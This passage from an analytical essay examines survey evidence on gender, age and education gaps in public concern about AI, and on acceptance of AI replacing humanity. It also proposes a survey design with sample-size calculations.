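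Fear for one's own job also can't explain much of the gap in general concern. In the same poll, 87% of women and 73% of men were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Since 58% of women and 68% of men were employed, about 23% of all women and 16% of all men feared for their own job. Even if all of these people were concerned about AI, and the remaining women and men were equally likely to be concerned, the gap would be under 2 points instead of 14. By the same calculation, job fears could explain at most about 5 points of the 12-point gap in the share who were "very concerned".

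A woman without a job may still worry about finding one, or about her husband's or daughter's job. *AI and the Future of Work* (The Policy Institute at King's College London, 2026) reports an Opinium survey of 2,000 people in Britain, conducted in April 2026. Among the 746 parents of children under 30, 56% of mothers and 43% of fathers were worried about how AI might affect their child's career. This 13-point gap exceeds its margin of error, which is at least 7 points. The mothers' own jobs may be more exposed than the fathers', but their children's prospects are much the same on average, so something besides the parents' own exposure probably contributes to the gap.

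The institute also surveyed 1,000 university students. These are the shares who agreed with each statement:

| AI... | Women | Men | Female students | Male students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is positive for humanity | 18% | 30% | 38% | 52% |
| is positive for the UK | 23% | 33% | 39% | 58% |
| will improve my life | 22% | 32% | 40% | 57% |
| will improve my work | – | – | 51% | 60% |

The gender gap is at least as wide among students as among the public, even though most students haven't started their careers. This suggests that the gap doesn't come from women and men holding different jobs. Students do choose different subjects, and a woman studying translation may already feel more threatened than a man studying engineering. But if that explained the gap, it should be widest on questions about work, where it is only 9 points.

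Men and women with the same exposure may also respond to it differently. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, compared men and women within the same occupations. Men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use generative AI in the most exposed fifth of jobs, but the study found no clear difference in the least exposed fifth. In an exposed job, a man who uses AI to get ahead may see it as an opportunity, while a female colleague may see it as a threat. This would help explain why Borwein and colleagues found that women saw more risk than men whether AI was likely to assist them or to automate their work.

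### Young people who haven't been hired yet

Gen Z is the generation most pessimistic about jobs in general, but its workers are no more afraid for their own jobs than other workers are. The differences in the right-hand column of Quinnipiac's table could all be due to chance, because the poll included perhaps 100 to 250 workers from each generation.

The question about one's own job leaves out the young people with the most to fear, those who can't find a first job. Many employed young people may work in shops, cafés and other settings that AI barely affects. Only 21% of employed Gen Z adults in the poll used AI at work, compared with 37% of millennials and 39% of Generation X.

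Some evidence suggests that employers are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Anthropic estimates that since ChatGPT's release, Americans aged 22 to 25 have started such jobs at a rate 14% lower than in 2022. The drop is barely statistically significant, but older workers show no similar drop. Unemployment among young people in exposed occupations has stayed flat, though that figure wouldn't include people who have never had a job. The decline in hiring became visible in 2024, the year before concern about AI began to rise sharply among under-30s in Pew's surveys.

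Exposure to job loss may not be enough to explain the gaps. According to The Policy Institute at King's College London, 62% of British students expect AI to replace more than a quarter of entry-level roles within three years, compared with 44% of the public. Students are about to apply for these jobs, yet they are far more likely than the public to think AI is positive for humanity (43% to 24%). Perhaps they expect to use it better than their competitors do.

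The age pattern is even stronger evidence against the hypothesis. In Pew's surveys, Americans aged 65 and over are at least as concerned about AI as any other age group, yet most have retired, so AI can't take their jobs.

### Graduates fear for their jobs and welcome AI

Graduates are more exposed than other workers, but in Quinnipiac's poll they are no more afraid for their own jobs and are less likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life. The share of graduates who fear for their jobs could still be up to about 8 points higher or lower than the share of non-graduates, given the poll's imprecision.

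In Britain, graduates worry more than other workers about AI's effect on their jobs. In a survey by the Policy Institute at King's College London, 45% of graduate workers (a group that includes people with some qualifications below a full degree) were worried about AI replacing their job, compared with 34% of other workers. Similarly, 36% of graduates thought they would probably need to retrain for another career because of AI, compared with 24% of other workers. But graduates were also more likely to be excited about AI making their job easier or more interesting, by 41% to 28%.

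Exposure can explain both optimism and fear about AI. If AI can draft a consultant's reports, it can make her more productive or make her employer question whether to keep her. People's overall view of AI depends on which outcome seems more likely and how well they could cope with losing their jobs. High earners, who tend to be the most exposed, also tend to have savings. In Quinnipiac's poll, 62% of workers in households earning over $200,000 a year used AI at work, and only 21% feared for their jobs.

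Worry about the wider economy varies much less. In the King's survey, 69% of the public, 69% of workers and 68% of students were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses. Exposure seems to affect people's expectations for themselves more than their worry about the wider economy.

Perceived threats to one's own work and to society can move in opposite directions. Jacobs found that British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, while Danish and especially Indian workers thought the reverse. There, workers who used AI on the job saw a greater threat to their own work but a smaller threat to society.

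### Deepfakes and other unequal harms

People whose jobs are safe may still fear AI for other reasons. A nurse, for example, may fear that somebody will use it to make sexual images of her. Ulea writes that such deepfakes have disproportionately affected women, but gives no figures. If they affect opinion much, the gender gap should be widest in the groups they target most. The Maryland poll found almost no gender gap on identity theft or impersonation, but that question also covers bank fraud, so the result is weak evidence about sexual images. Pollsters would need to ask about those separately.

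Women may also expect a smaller share of the gains. Northeastern University cites 2025 figures showing that women make up about a quarter of the world's technology workforce and less than a fifth of its senior leaders. A woman could reasonably view AI less favourably because its profits go to other people, even if it never harms her.

Some women report that AI has already harmed them in other ways. In the King's survey, 46% of female students said AI tools had worsened their ability to think, while 26% said the tools had improved it. Among male students, 28% said worsened and 41% said improved. These answers don't show that AI affects women's and men's thinking differently, since people are poor judges of their own abilities and men may be more confident in theirs. But a student who believes a tool is making her less capable has a personal reason to distrust it, whatever happens to her job.

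### Extinction as a test

Human extinction would kill the bricklayer as surely as the payroll clerk. If women worry more about AI only because they have more to lose from it personally, the gender gap should disappear when the question is about extinction. The other explanations make different predictions:

| If the gender gap in worry comes from... | Women think extinction likelier? | Women more concerned about it? |
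|---|---|---|
| Personal exposure alone | No | No |
| A stronger dislike of risk | No | Yes |
| A general distrust of AI | Yes | Yes |

Men and women gave nearly the same answers when YouGov's 2025 survey asked about likely causes of extinction. This is evidence against general distrust of AI as an explanation for the gender gap. Only a direct question about concern would distinguish between the other two explanations.

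If women were more concerned about extinction, exposure to job loss could not be the whole explanation. It might still contribute indirectly, because someone who fears losing her job to AI may give a gloomier answer to any question about AI. Pollsters could check for this by asking half of their respondents about extinction before mentioning jobs. They could also compare retired men and women, who have no jobs at stake. A gap that remained in both cases would need another cause, such as different attitudes to risk or a greater willingness among women to report fear.

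If personal exposure explains concern about AI, young people should be more concerned than older people, because they have more years of life to lose. YouGov found this in 2023, but exposure doesn't explain why young people also thought extinction within ten years was more likely.

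## Do the gaps carry over to accepting AI in humanity's place?

Nobody knows, because no published survey seems to have asked people directly whether it would be acceptable for AI to take humanity's place and then split the answers by gender, age or education. Pollsters have asked related questions, such as how bad human extinction would be and whether AI should govern, but a gap on those questions might not carry over to this one.

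Some people welcome the prospect of AI replacing humanity. Guillaume Verdon, who co-founded the effective accelerationism movement, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so it makes no difference to him whether future minds run on brains or chips. It is unknown how many ordinary people agree.

Worry is a poor guide to acceptance, because one person may think replacement likely and terrible while another thinks it unlikely and welcome. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), researchers asked 1,100 people to rate statements about AI in ten years' time, separately for how likely each was and how good or bad it would be. These are the averages for some of them, on scales from −100% to +100%:

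| In 10 years, AI... | Likely or unlikely | Good or bad |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +68% | −66% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18% | −46% |
| leads to personal loneliness | +26% | −44% |
| destroys humanity | −20% | −43% |
| decides about our death | −33% | −51% |

Participants thought a loss of control far more likely than the destruction of humanity, but rated the two about equally bad. They also rated the destruction of humanity no worse than loneliness, which is hard to take literally. Perhaps many people gave a mild rating to something they couldn't picture. The average also doesn't show how many participants would accept humanity's destruction. If 43% had chosen the worst rating and everyone else the midpoint, the average would be −43% with nobody in favour. The averages cover all participants, so they can't show whether groups differed.

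Even a strong link between worry and acceptance wouldn't produce much of a gender gap in acceptance. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 47% of men and 65% of women were concerned about AI. Suppose 2% of concerned people and 8% of everyone else would accept replacement (both figures are invented). Then about 5% of men and 4% of women would accept it. A small difference in acceptance between worried men and worried women could cancel or reverse that gap.

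### Five futures to keep apart

"AI replaces humanity" could describe several quite different futures:

| Scenario | What happens to people | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Violent extinction | AI kills everyone | AI, whatever it is like |
| Voluntary dying out | People choose not to have children, and the last of them die of old age | Perhaps nothing that thinks |
| Gradual loss of control | People live on, but AI makes the important decisions and nobody can take them back | People without power |
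| Succession by conscious AI | AI takes humanity's place | Minds that can enjoy things and suffer |
| Succession by unconscious AI | AI takes humanity's place | Machines that feel nothing |

Either kind of succession could happen violently or by consent, so researchers have to tell survey respondents both how humanity ends and what comes after it.

Loss of control is the scenario pollsters are most likely to ask about, usually by asking for a forecast. The Swedish survey in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) asked whether AI development will lead to superintelligent machines that humans can't control. People who said yes then chose when, from less than a year to more than 20 years away. Their answers don't show whether they dread or welcome that outcome.

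Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes human extinction bad. On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves, so a painless and voluntary end would not be bad at all. On a further-loss view, extinction is also bad because the world would lose everything people would have gone on to enjoy, discover and make. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without people, for example because human life contains so much suffering, though most of them oppose killing anyone to bring this about.

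Suppose three people say it would be acceptable for humanity to die out by choice and leave the Earth to conscious AI. Leila doesn't mind because nobody gets hurt. Marcus believes the AI will carry on science, friendship and music. Petra thinks the planet would be better off without people. If the AI turned out to feel nothing, Marcus would probably change his mind, but the other two would have no reason to. Researchers whose question doesn't mention consciousness would count all three as holding the same opinion.

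The word "human" is also ambiguous. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use it for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Someone who thinks of AI as humanity's children could therefore oppose "human extinction" and still accept AI taking humanity's place.

### Asking about a future that goes well

Blue Rose Research came closest to asking directly whether people would accept AI in humanity's place when it polled just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies would count as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 67% took a negative view of an AI-run future. In the same poll, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 72% opposed legal rights for AI and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist.

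People are still alive in all of these futures. Someone who would let a superintelligent AI run the world may expect it to look after people, and might be appalled by a world without them. The share who would accept AI replacing humanity is therefore probably well below the 41% who didn't reject a world run by AI, some of whom must have been unsure. Teslo's headline figures are for all adults and don't show whether men and women differ.

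The pollster's politics are a reason for some caution. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises an earlier Blue Rose report on AI as a messaging document for the Democratic Party, citing a final slide about which rhetoric gains the party support. ITIF isn't neutral either, as it is a think tank that generally argues against restricting technology. Its complaint also concerns a different questionnaire.

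### How bad would extinction be?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied moral judgements about extinction in 2,507 people. In their first study, 143 of 183 Americans called human extinction bad when the only other answer was "not bad". The other 40 (22%) may have favoured extinction, but they could also have regarded it as natural or thought that the dead can't mind. On average, participants felt strongly that humanity should prevent its own extinction (6.0 on a scale of 1 to 7). With only 183 people, a gender gap in "not bad" answers would have to exceed 12 percentage points to rule out chance.

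The main experiments use a comparison devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which step down was greater. Choosing the first step suggests that the deaths matter most. Choosing the second means that extinction is uniquely bad, because it also ends humanity's future. The table shows the share who chose the second step:

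| What participants read | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% | – |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants would reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Without prompting, most people reason much like equivalence theorists and focus on the deaths. They move towards a further-loss view when somebody describes the future that extinction would prevent. If deaths are the main objection, a peaceful succession might meet less resistance than polls about extinction suggest. However, none of these versions includes an AI successor. Participants in the utopia version were told that after extinction all human knowledge and culture would "be lost forever", whereas AI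 might preserve them. The version in which people can't have children is the closest to voluntary extinction, but nobody in it chose to be sterile.

These figures also exclude the people most relevant to acceptance. A pro-extinctionist might well rank the death of everyone as better than the death of 80%, and Schubert and colleagues put the second question only to participants who gave the expected ranking. In the plain version, 17% of the British adults, 12% of the Americans and 34% of the Oxford students gave a different ranking. Many of them may have misread the task. But among the students the share fell to 15% in the utopia version, a bigger drop than chance would easily produce, so either the longer text was clearer or some of those students had meant their answers.

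The results cover whole samples and aren't broken down by gender, age or education, and comparing the samples can't replace that breakdown. Women made up 35% of the British adults, 49% of the Americans and 61% of the students, but the share who found extinction uniquely bad was lowest among the Americans. The students were also younger, and all attended a highly selective university.

In the first study, people who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse (r = 0.51, a fairly strong correlation). Worry about AI could therefore go together with accepting AI in humanity's place. A young woman who expects AI to take her job and damage public life might be very worried and, for that reason, less attached to humanity's long-term future. We don't know whether many people think this way, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that the most worried group is the least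 accepting.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* covers five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but people thought it would have to be around 30% before preventing it became the highest priority. They still considered prevention a priority that deserves far more resources, alongside other important issues, so the 30% figure doesn't mean they find a lower risk acceptable. The studies concern extinction in general, not replacement by AI, and the published summary gives no results by gender, age or education.

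### Banning conscious and superhuman AI

The Sentience Institute, a research non-profit, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in the United States since 2021. Among people with an opinion, support for a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences, was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

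Conscious AI can't take humanity's place unless somebody builds it, so people who want to ban it presumably don't want it to replace us. But some of them may want the ban to protect the AI. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, so at least a third of respondents must have wanted both the respect and the ban. People may also oppose a ban without accepting replacement, because they think a ban would fail or that China would ignore it. The 37% who didn't back a ban on smarter-than-human AI are at best a loose upper bound on the share who would accept replacement.

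Most respondents also disliked the idea of people becoming machines. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers and 72% supported a global ban on robot-human hybrids.

Results from the 2024 wave also depend on the choice of panel. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same questions to 1,099 people recruited through the polling company Ipsos and other large panels and to 1,510 people on Prolific. The 66% support for a ban on sentient AI comes from the first sample, while support on Prolific was 57%. The 9-point difference is more than twice its margin of error, and differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI don't reliably explain such discrepancies. Pauketat and colleagues treat the Ipsos sample as nationally representative, though it too consists of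 volunteers.

Pauketat and colleagues calculate that sex accounts for almost none of the difference between the two samples. But the samples had nearly the same share of women, so sex couldn't have explained a difference between them even if men and women disagreed completely. The regressions include age and sex, but they predict broad indexes, such as perceived threat, and not support for a ban on its own. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave in 2025 with a supplement but doesn't give its results.

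### Young voters and government by AI

Only one of these polls has full splits by gender, age and education. In autumn 2025 the Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group, sponsored this survey of 1,496 likely American voters under 40. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) has the crosstabs, and Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) has the original question wording.

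The first AI question began by telling respondents that many Americans are unhappy with government officials and politicians. It then asked whether, if AI continues to improve, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control most policy decisions. The next question opened with dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court, and the last one with wars around the world. Each introduction gave people a reason to say yes. The answers split by gender as follows:

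| AI would control... | Support: men | Support: women | Oppose: men | Oppose: women | Not sure: men | Not sure: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most public policy decisions | 46% | 37% | 47% | 50% | 7% | 13% |
| Which rights people have | 39% | 32% | 54% | 57% | 7% | 11% |
| The world's largest militaries | 38% | 32% | 56% | 56% | 6% | 12% |

Men were more supportive on all three, and the 9-point gap on public policy exceeds its margin of error of about 6 points. But almost equal shares of men and women were opposed. On control of the military, the entire gap in support comes from more women being unsure.

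The differences by age and education are wider. About half of the voters under 30 supported AI control of policy, compared with 36% of those aged 30 to 34 and 27% of those aged 35 to 39. Support was 70% among people who hadn't finished high school (only 86 respondents), 48% among those with just a high school diploma and 34% among college graduates.

Some of these answers look careless. Among self-described Democrats, 17% "strongly approved" of President Trump's performance, which was the first answer listed. Conservatives were far more likely than liberals to support AI control of policy (55% to 28%), yet Republicans and Democrats hardly differed (46% to 42%). The first answer was "very conservative" on the ideology question and "strongly support" on the AI questions, so people who always chose the first answer would be counted as conservatives who support AI control.

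Bogus respondents like these could create most of the gender gap. If 15% of the men and 6% of the women in this poll were bogus and always chose a "support" answer, about 36% of the genuine men and 33% of the genuine women would support AI control of policy. The assumed 9-point difference in bogus respondents is the same as in Mercer's test. Rasmussen Reports conducted the survey partly by telephone, which may have reduced the number of bogus respondents.

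The Heartland Institute (2025) presented the poll as "shocking" evidence that many young voters are ready to give AI unprecedented authority. Even if all the answers were sincere, they would concern who should govern people, not whether humanity should continue to exist. A young man who is fed up with Congress may want AI to do his senator's job without wanting it to take humanity's place.

### Designing the missing survey

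A survey on acceptance could begin with a short description like this one:

> Imagine that 300 years from now there are no human beings. Nobody killed them or forced them. People chose to have fewer and fewer children, until the last of them died of old age. Machines with artificial intelligence now do everything that people used to do. These machines have feelings, much as people did. Would it be acceptable or unacceptable for the future to turn out this way?

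A second group would read that the machines have no feelings or experiences. The text avoids the words "replace" and "extinction" because they suggest an answer. Respondents would choose from four answers, from "completely acceptable" to "completely unacceptable", plus "not sure", and half would see the four in reverse order. A follow-up question would ask whether this future would be better or worse than one in which people live on, because people can find something acceptable without thinking it good.

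A third group would read that the machines killed everyone. Hardly anybody sincerely finds that acceptable, so the percentages of men and women who call it acceptable would give a rough measure of careless answering by each sex.

Half of the respondents should answer the acceptance question before any others on AI, and the other half should answer it after saying how likely they think such a future is and how much it concerns them. YouGov found the same level of concern about extinction in 2023 after changing the earlier questions, but acceptance is a less familiar subject and people's answers may be easier to sway. Interviews beforehand would show whether people understand the description or are making up an opinion on the spot.

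After reading the story, respondents would say whether anyone killed the people in it, whether any humans are alive at the end, and whether the machines have feelings. Anyone who gets an answer wrong could reread the text and try again. Simply dropping those who fail would be risky in a study of education gaps, because people with less schooling may fail more often and those who remained wouldn't be typical of their group. The researchers should report the results with and without those who failed.

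Acceptance is probably rare, so the survey has to be large. Suppose that 6% of men and 3% of women would accept replacement. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the expected size if it exists. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people required in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.06 and p₂ is 0.03. The sum is 0.0564 + 0.0291 = 0.0855, and dividing it by 0.03² gives 95. Multiplying by 7.84 gives about 745 men and 745 women. If weighting makes the survey as imprecise as the AI Policy Institute's poll, which had a design effect of 1.85, the survey needs about 1,380 of each, or 2,760 people for a single version of the question.

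An ordinary poll of 1,000 people with the same design effect would have about a 39% chance of detecting this gap. If the true figures were 5% and 4%, detecting the gap would take about 12,500 men and 12,500 women. Testing whether a 3-point gender gap disappears when the machines have no feelings would take around 11,000 people, because the test compares two gaps.

Pew could run the basic version of this test by adding one question to a survey of its probability panel. Judging by the margins of error in its February 2026 survey, the question would have a 99% chance of detecting a gap between 6% of men and 3% of women, and about a 73% chance of detecting the same gap between adults under 30 and those 65 and over.

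### When careless answers outnumber sincere ones

A few careless respondents do little harm when the public is evenly split on a question, but they can outnumber the people who sincerely hold the minority view when nearly everyone agrees. In Mercer's test, one in ten people claimed to have visited the International Space Station, which is higher than the share of either men or women in this example who would accept the end of humanity.

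Suppose that 10% of both men and women answer at random, and half of these call replacement acceptable. The survey would then find 10.4% acceptance among men and 7.7% among women. The gap would still be close to 3 points, but about half of the men and two thirds of the women who appear to accept replacement would have answered at random. An analysis of who these people are and what else they believe would mostly describe careless respondents. The random answers would also raise the required sample from 1,380 to nearly 3,300 in each group.

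Careless answers can also create a false gender gap if men give more of them than women. If 3% of both sexes would accept replacement, but 14% of men and 5% of women answered at random, the survey would show 9.6% of men and 5.4% of women in favour, a gap of 4 points. Even if 6% of women and 3% of men would really accept replacement, the same rates of random answering would make men appear more accepting.

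Asking about the version in which machines kill everyone would reveal this problem. In the example with no real gap, about 7% of men and 2.5% of women would call the killing acceptable just by clicking at random. Subtracting those figures from the results for the peaceful version leaves slightly under 3% for each sex, but the subtraction adds sampling error, so the survey would need more respondents.

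Asking the question again near the end, with the answers in a different order, would also help, because someone who clicks at random will call replacement acceptable both times only about a quarter of the time. But if 10% of each sex answered at random, nearly half of the women who gave that answer twice would still be random clickers. The researchers should therefore also ask everyone who accepts replacement to explain why in a sentence or two. A survey of 2,760 people would produce only about 125 sincere explanations, along with many meaningless ones. Two readers who don't know each respondent's gender, age or education could sort them in an afternoon, separating people like Leila from people like Marcus and Petra.
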